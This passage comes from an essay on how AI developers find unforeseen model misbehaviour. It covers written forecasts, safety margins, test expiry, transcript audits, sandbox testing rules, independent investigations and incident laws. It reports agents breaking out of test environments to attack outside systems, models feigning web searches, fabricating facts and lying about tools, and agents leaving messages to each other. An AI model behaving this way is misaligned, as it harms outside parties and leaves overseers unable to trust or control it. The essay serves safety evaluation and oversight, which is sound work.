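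The table gives six of the results, as cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
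| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |

If OpenAI had promised to investigate any behaviour whose rate was at least three times the forecast or at most a third of it, it would have had to investigate three of the 20 behaviours (the first three in the table). Lying about tools had become three times as common, but it would not have met the condition because the simulation had predicted the increase.

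Some surprises are due to chance. Even if the forecast of 1.3 cases of extremist content is right, a sample of 100,000 replies will contain five or more cases about 1% of the time, which matters for a developer that tracks many behaviours. But chance can't explain 35 cases of calculator hacking when the forecast was 1.7.

Surprisingly low rates take larger samples to detect. If a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies is right, the chance of seeing none in 100,000 replies is still 18%. It would take about 176,000 replies without a case to bring this below 5%. An unexpectedly low rate is much easier to detect when the behaviour is common. If a developer correctly expects a model to misbehave in 4% of trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 trials is about one in 200,000. A developer who gets that result should find out why before treating it as good news. Claude Sonnet 4.5's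 near-perfect blackmail score would have been worth investigating for this reason, since the model misbehaved much more in unfamiliar situations.

Williams and colleagues investigated why the calculator hacking forecast was wrong and attributed the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, rather than to changes in what users asked. The error had therefore exposed a fault in the test. Without the written forecast, OpenAI might have gone on believing that calculator hacking had nearly disappeared, when it had tripled.

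Writing the forecasts down also made it harder to exaggerate how well the method worked. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. But they were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the ones a developer most needs to predict. The researchers had updated the forecasts after the model's release, though before seeing the results.

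Trials with people need written predictions too. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers register each trial in advance and make it large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry them. If they find no significant effect, they should also show that the results rule out one of that size. Researchers need to set the size beforehand because it determines whether a result is reassuring. In the 2026 laboratory trial with novices, the plausible range reached 2.62 times the unaided success rate, which would reassure someone worried about a fivefold increase but not someone worried about a doubling.

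Predictions take little effort to write, but a developer can make them useless by choosing ranges so wide that no result would count as a surprise. Staff could also blame every wrong prediction on the simulation. Publishing the predictions and scoring them over several releases would make both habits visible.

### Margins, retesting and expiry dates

Developers test at intervals, so a model can cross a threshold between tests. With a safety margin, developers act while the model is still below the threshold. The margin has to cover whatever the model could gain before the next test.

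Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ability doubles every four months and a developer tests for it every six months. Ordinary progress multiplies the ability by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. If a model also jumps seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking, the gain is 2^(13/4), or about 9.5. A sixfold margin like the one Anthropic dropped would cover ordinary progress alone, but not ordinary progress and the jump together.

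This calculation works only for abilities that can be measured in multiples, and many can't. Wide margins also lead to more precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. A margin becomes a formality if the developer moves it whenever a model gets close.

Developers can also retest after a set gain in capability instead of waiting for a date. Trials with people can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift. For a new model, the developer would calculate

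predicted uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

where the β values come from the earlier trials. It would run a full new trial if the prediction passed a level set in advance, and occasionally as a spot check.

This would save a lot of time, but the formula would itself be calibrated on older models. A formula based on Anthropic's automated biology tests, for example, would have rated Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as equal, despite the gap between them on the protein-design project. It could also miss a large gain once the benchmarks are saturated. The developer should therefore schedule the spot checks whatever the formula predicts.

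An expiry date is meant to stop people from relying on a test after it has stopped working. Anthropic seems to have relied on LAB-Bench in this way. The test would lapse after a year, say, or once models averaged 90%, unless someone showed that it still worked. A fresh positive control would be good evidence that it did. The main drawback is that scores from different years become harder to compare, although developers can reduce this problem by running both the old and new tests on one or two models.

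Nobody seems to have published a trial of expiry dates for AI tests, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on the airport practice of replacing images. Expiry dates would achieve little if the team that runs a test could renew it with only a signature.

### Searching without a list

Fixed tests cover only what their designers thought of. Developers can also look through what a model has done and ask whether anything seems wrong.

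The simplest way is to review large collections of transcripts. This is how Anthropic found the break-ins that its pre-release audits hadn't led it to expect. Anthropic later ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found several more misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in outside. A fixed test wouldn't have revealed these faults, because the tests were running in the faulty environments.

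Automated audits create new situations instead of waiting for a problem to appear. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, one of the most useful scores was for "unprompted bizarre behaviour", and Bowman found many incriminating examples by reading transcripts that scored high on it. Judging whether a transcript is bizarre doesn't require guessing in advance what form a problem will take.

But an automated audit also depends on its starting instructions. In *AuditBench*, the agent could read summaries produced by Petri, a general-purpose auditing program whose standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The summaries helped the agent detect deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they made it worse at detecting a hidden concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The agent followed up on what Petri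 had flagged instead of exploring for itself, and human auditors could easily do the same with a report from an automated tool.

Tests built from real use avoid some of this, because users' requests are already varied. OpenAI's fixed tests hadn't included calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on a simulated deployment of that model, and the audit detected the behaviour. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

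Such tests are also much harder for a model to recognise. An AI detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Simulation is harder for agents that use tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real run and one simulated run mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitating model more information, such as a copy of the code the original agent had worked on, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

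Another difficulty is that only the developer has its users' recent conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data, so outsiders could make rough forecasts this way.

Open-ended searches for new behaviour tend to narrow over time, because developers name each behaviour they find and build an automated grader for it, and running graders is cheaper than having people read transcripts. To prevent this, a developer could reserve some reading time for transcripts that no grader has flagged, and record how often readers find something new in them.

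### The testing rules of August 2026

After its security incidents, Anthropic adopted new rules for hacking tests and asked outside testers of its unreleased models to follow them too.

Testers must now verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also first have the model search the environment for weaknesses, offline and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. This checking most directly addresses the open connections that nobody noticed. It takes time, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a short check could miss a weakness that one of them finds. It would become a formality if people ticked a box without looking. A developer could test for that by occasionally leaving a harmless fault in the setup and seeing whether the check finds it.

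Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents stuck on an impossible task often look for a way round it. In OpenAI's ExploitGym run, tasks that no OpenAI model had solved dominated the agents' message board. Confirming this can take a lot of work for the hardest tasks, since someone has to find a solution. Excluding impossible tasks also removes one of the conditions that brought out the misbehaviour. This makes sense for tests of ability, but developers should still include impossible tasks in some behaviour tests to learn how models react to them.

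Anthropic also wants testers to state limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to think that real systems are simulated, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. This rule takes almost no effort to follow, and there is decent evidence for it. In Anthropic's reruns, a firm note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking the real company. However, a model that behaves well after a clear instruction may behave differently for a user who forgets to give one, so some tests should leave the instruction out.

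Finally, a monitor must watch each run, end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope, and alert a person. Anthropic's version also blocks the action. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that blocking alone would be a failure, because every attempt is a sign of misalignment, and that the alert helps only if the person investigates. The criticism is fair, given that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June and the staff let the run continue. Under Anthropic's rule, the run would have stopped by default, and the staff would have needed a reason to restart it.

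No one has published results showing how well these rules work together. Anthropic resumed its hacking tests with the rules in place, but a few months without incidents would be weak evidence that they work, because the original incidents affected only a handful of 141,006 runs.

### Independent investigations and incident reports

A developer that finds alarming behaviour still has to work out what it means. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, and that researchers who have looked into such cases have mostly found innocent explanations. The developer also has an interest in finding an innocent explanation.

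On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for outside investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep records of all such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

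METR proposes that investigators establish what the model did, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in its training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

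The six-day investigation at OpenAI was much narrower. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts. Redwood Research notes that they took no payment and didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out. Their summary, as republished by beSpacific (2026), lists the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned fixes as out of scope. Even so, the investigators corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive, which was valuable because a company is unlikely to look for a fix to a problem it has misunderstood.

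Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate its incidents, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. If short, invited reviews become the normal response to every incident, companies could treat them as a way to close the matter. The scope of each review therefore matters, since investigators will miss a poor response to warnings if they aren't able to examine what staff did.

Incident reporting laws require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Reports from several companies could reveal a pattern in incidents that each company would see only once.

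A developer can report only what it has recognised, though, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The definition of an incident also limits what gets reported. As passed in 2025, SB 53 mostly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to bring this out, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A strange new behaviour that has hurt nobody may not qualify, even though a warning would be most useful then. A broader definition would catch more of these cases, but it would also produce more reports that officials don't read.

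### Which proposals can find a behaviour nobody has named?

Margins give developers more time and expiry dates make them replace old tests, but neither detects behaviour. Positive controls and planted cases contain flaws that someone has already imagined, but they can still be used to estimate how good auditors are at finding a flaw they haven't been told about. The 22% to 51% range in *AuditBench* suggests that this estimate would be rough.

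A written prediction covers only the behaviours it lists, but investigating a surprising result can reveal others. If a familiar score suddenly improves, for example, investigators might find that the model has a new way of recognising tests.

A monitor that enforces a boundary can catch some completely new behaviour, because its designers don't need to predict why or how a model might cross that boundary. It would be less useful for misconduct inside the boundary. For example, OpenAI's agents left their first messages to each other on a service they had permission to use.

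Open-ended search is the only proposal that looks directly for behaviour that no one has yet named, and Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a behaviour it could find. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about one in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and their audit found no new kind. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in their sample of roughly 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

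The calculation assumes that the auditors will notice any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. Little evidence supports this assumption, but a positive control could test it. Someone could hide ten examples of an invented behaviour among the 700,000 replies and see whether the auditors find them.

Even a perfect audit could miss rarer behaviour. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, there is about a 90% chance that a million simulated conversations won't include it. A larger sample would be more likely to include it, but wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on tools or access no earlier model had, because the old conversations would give the new model no opportunity to fail in that way.
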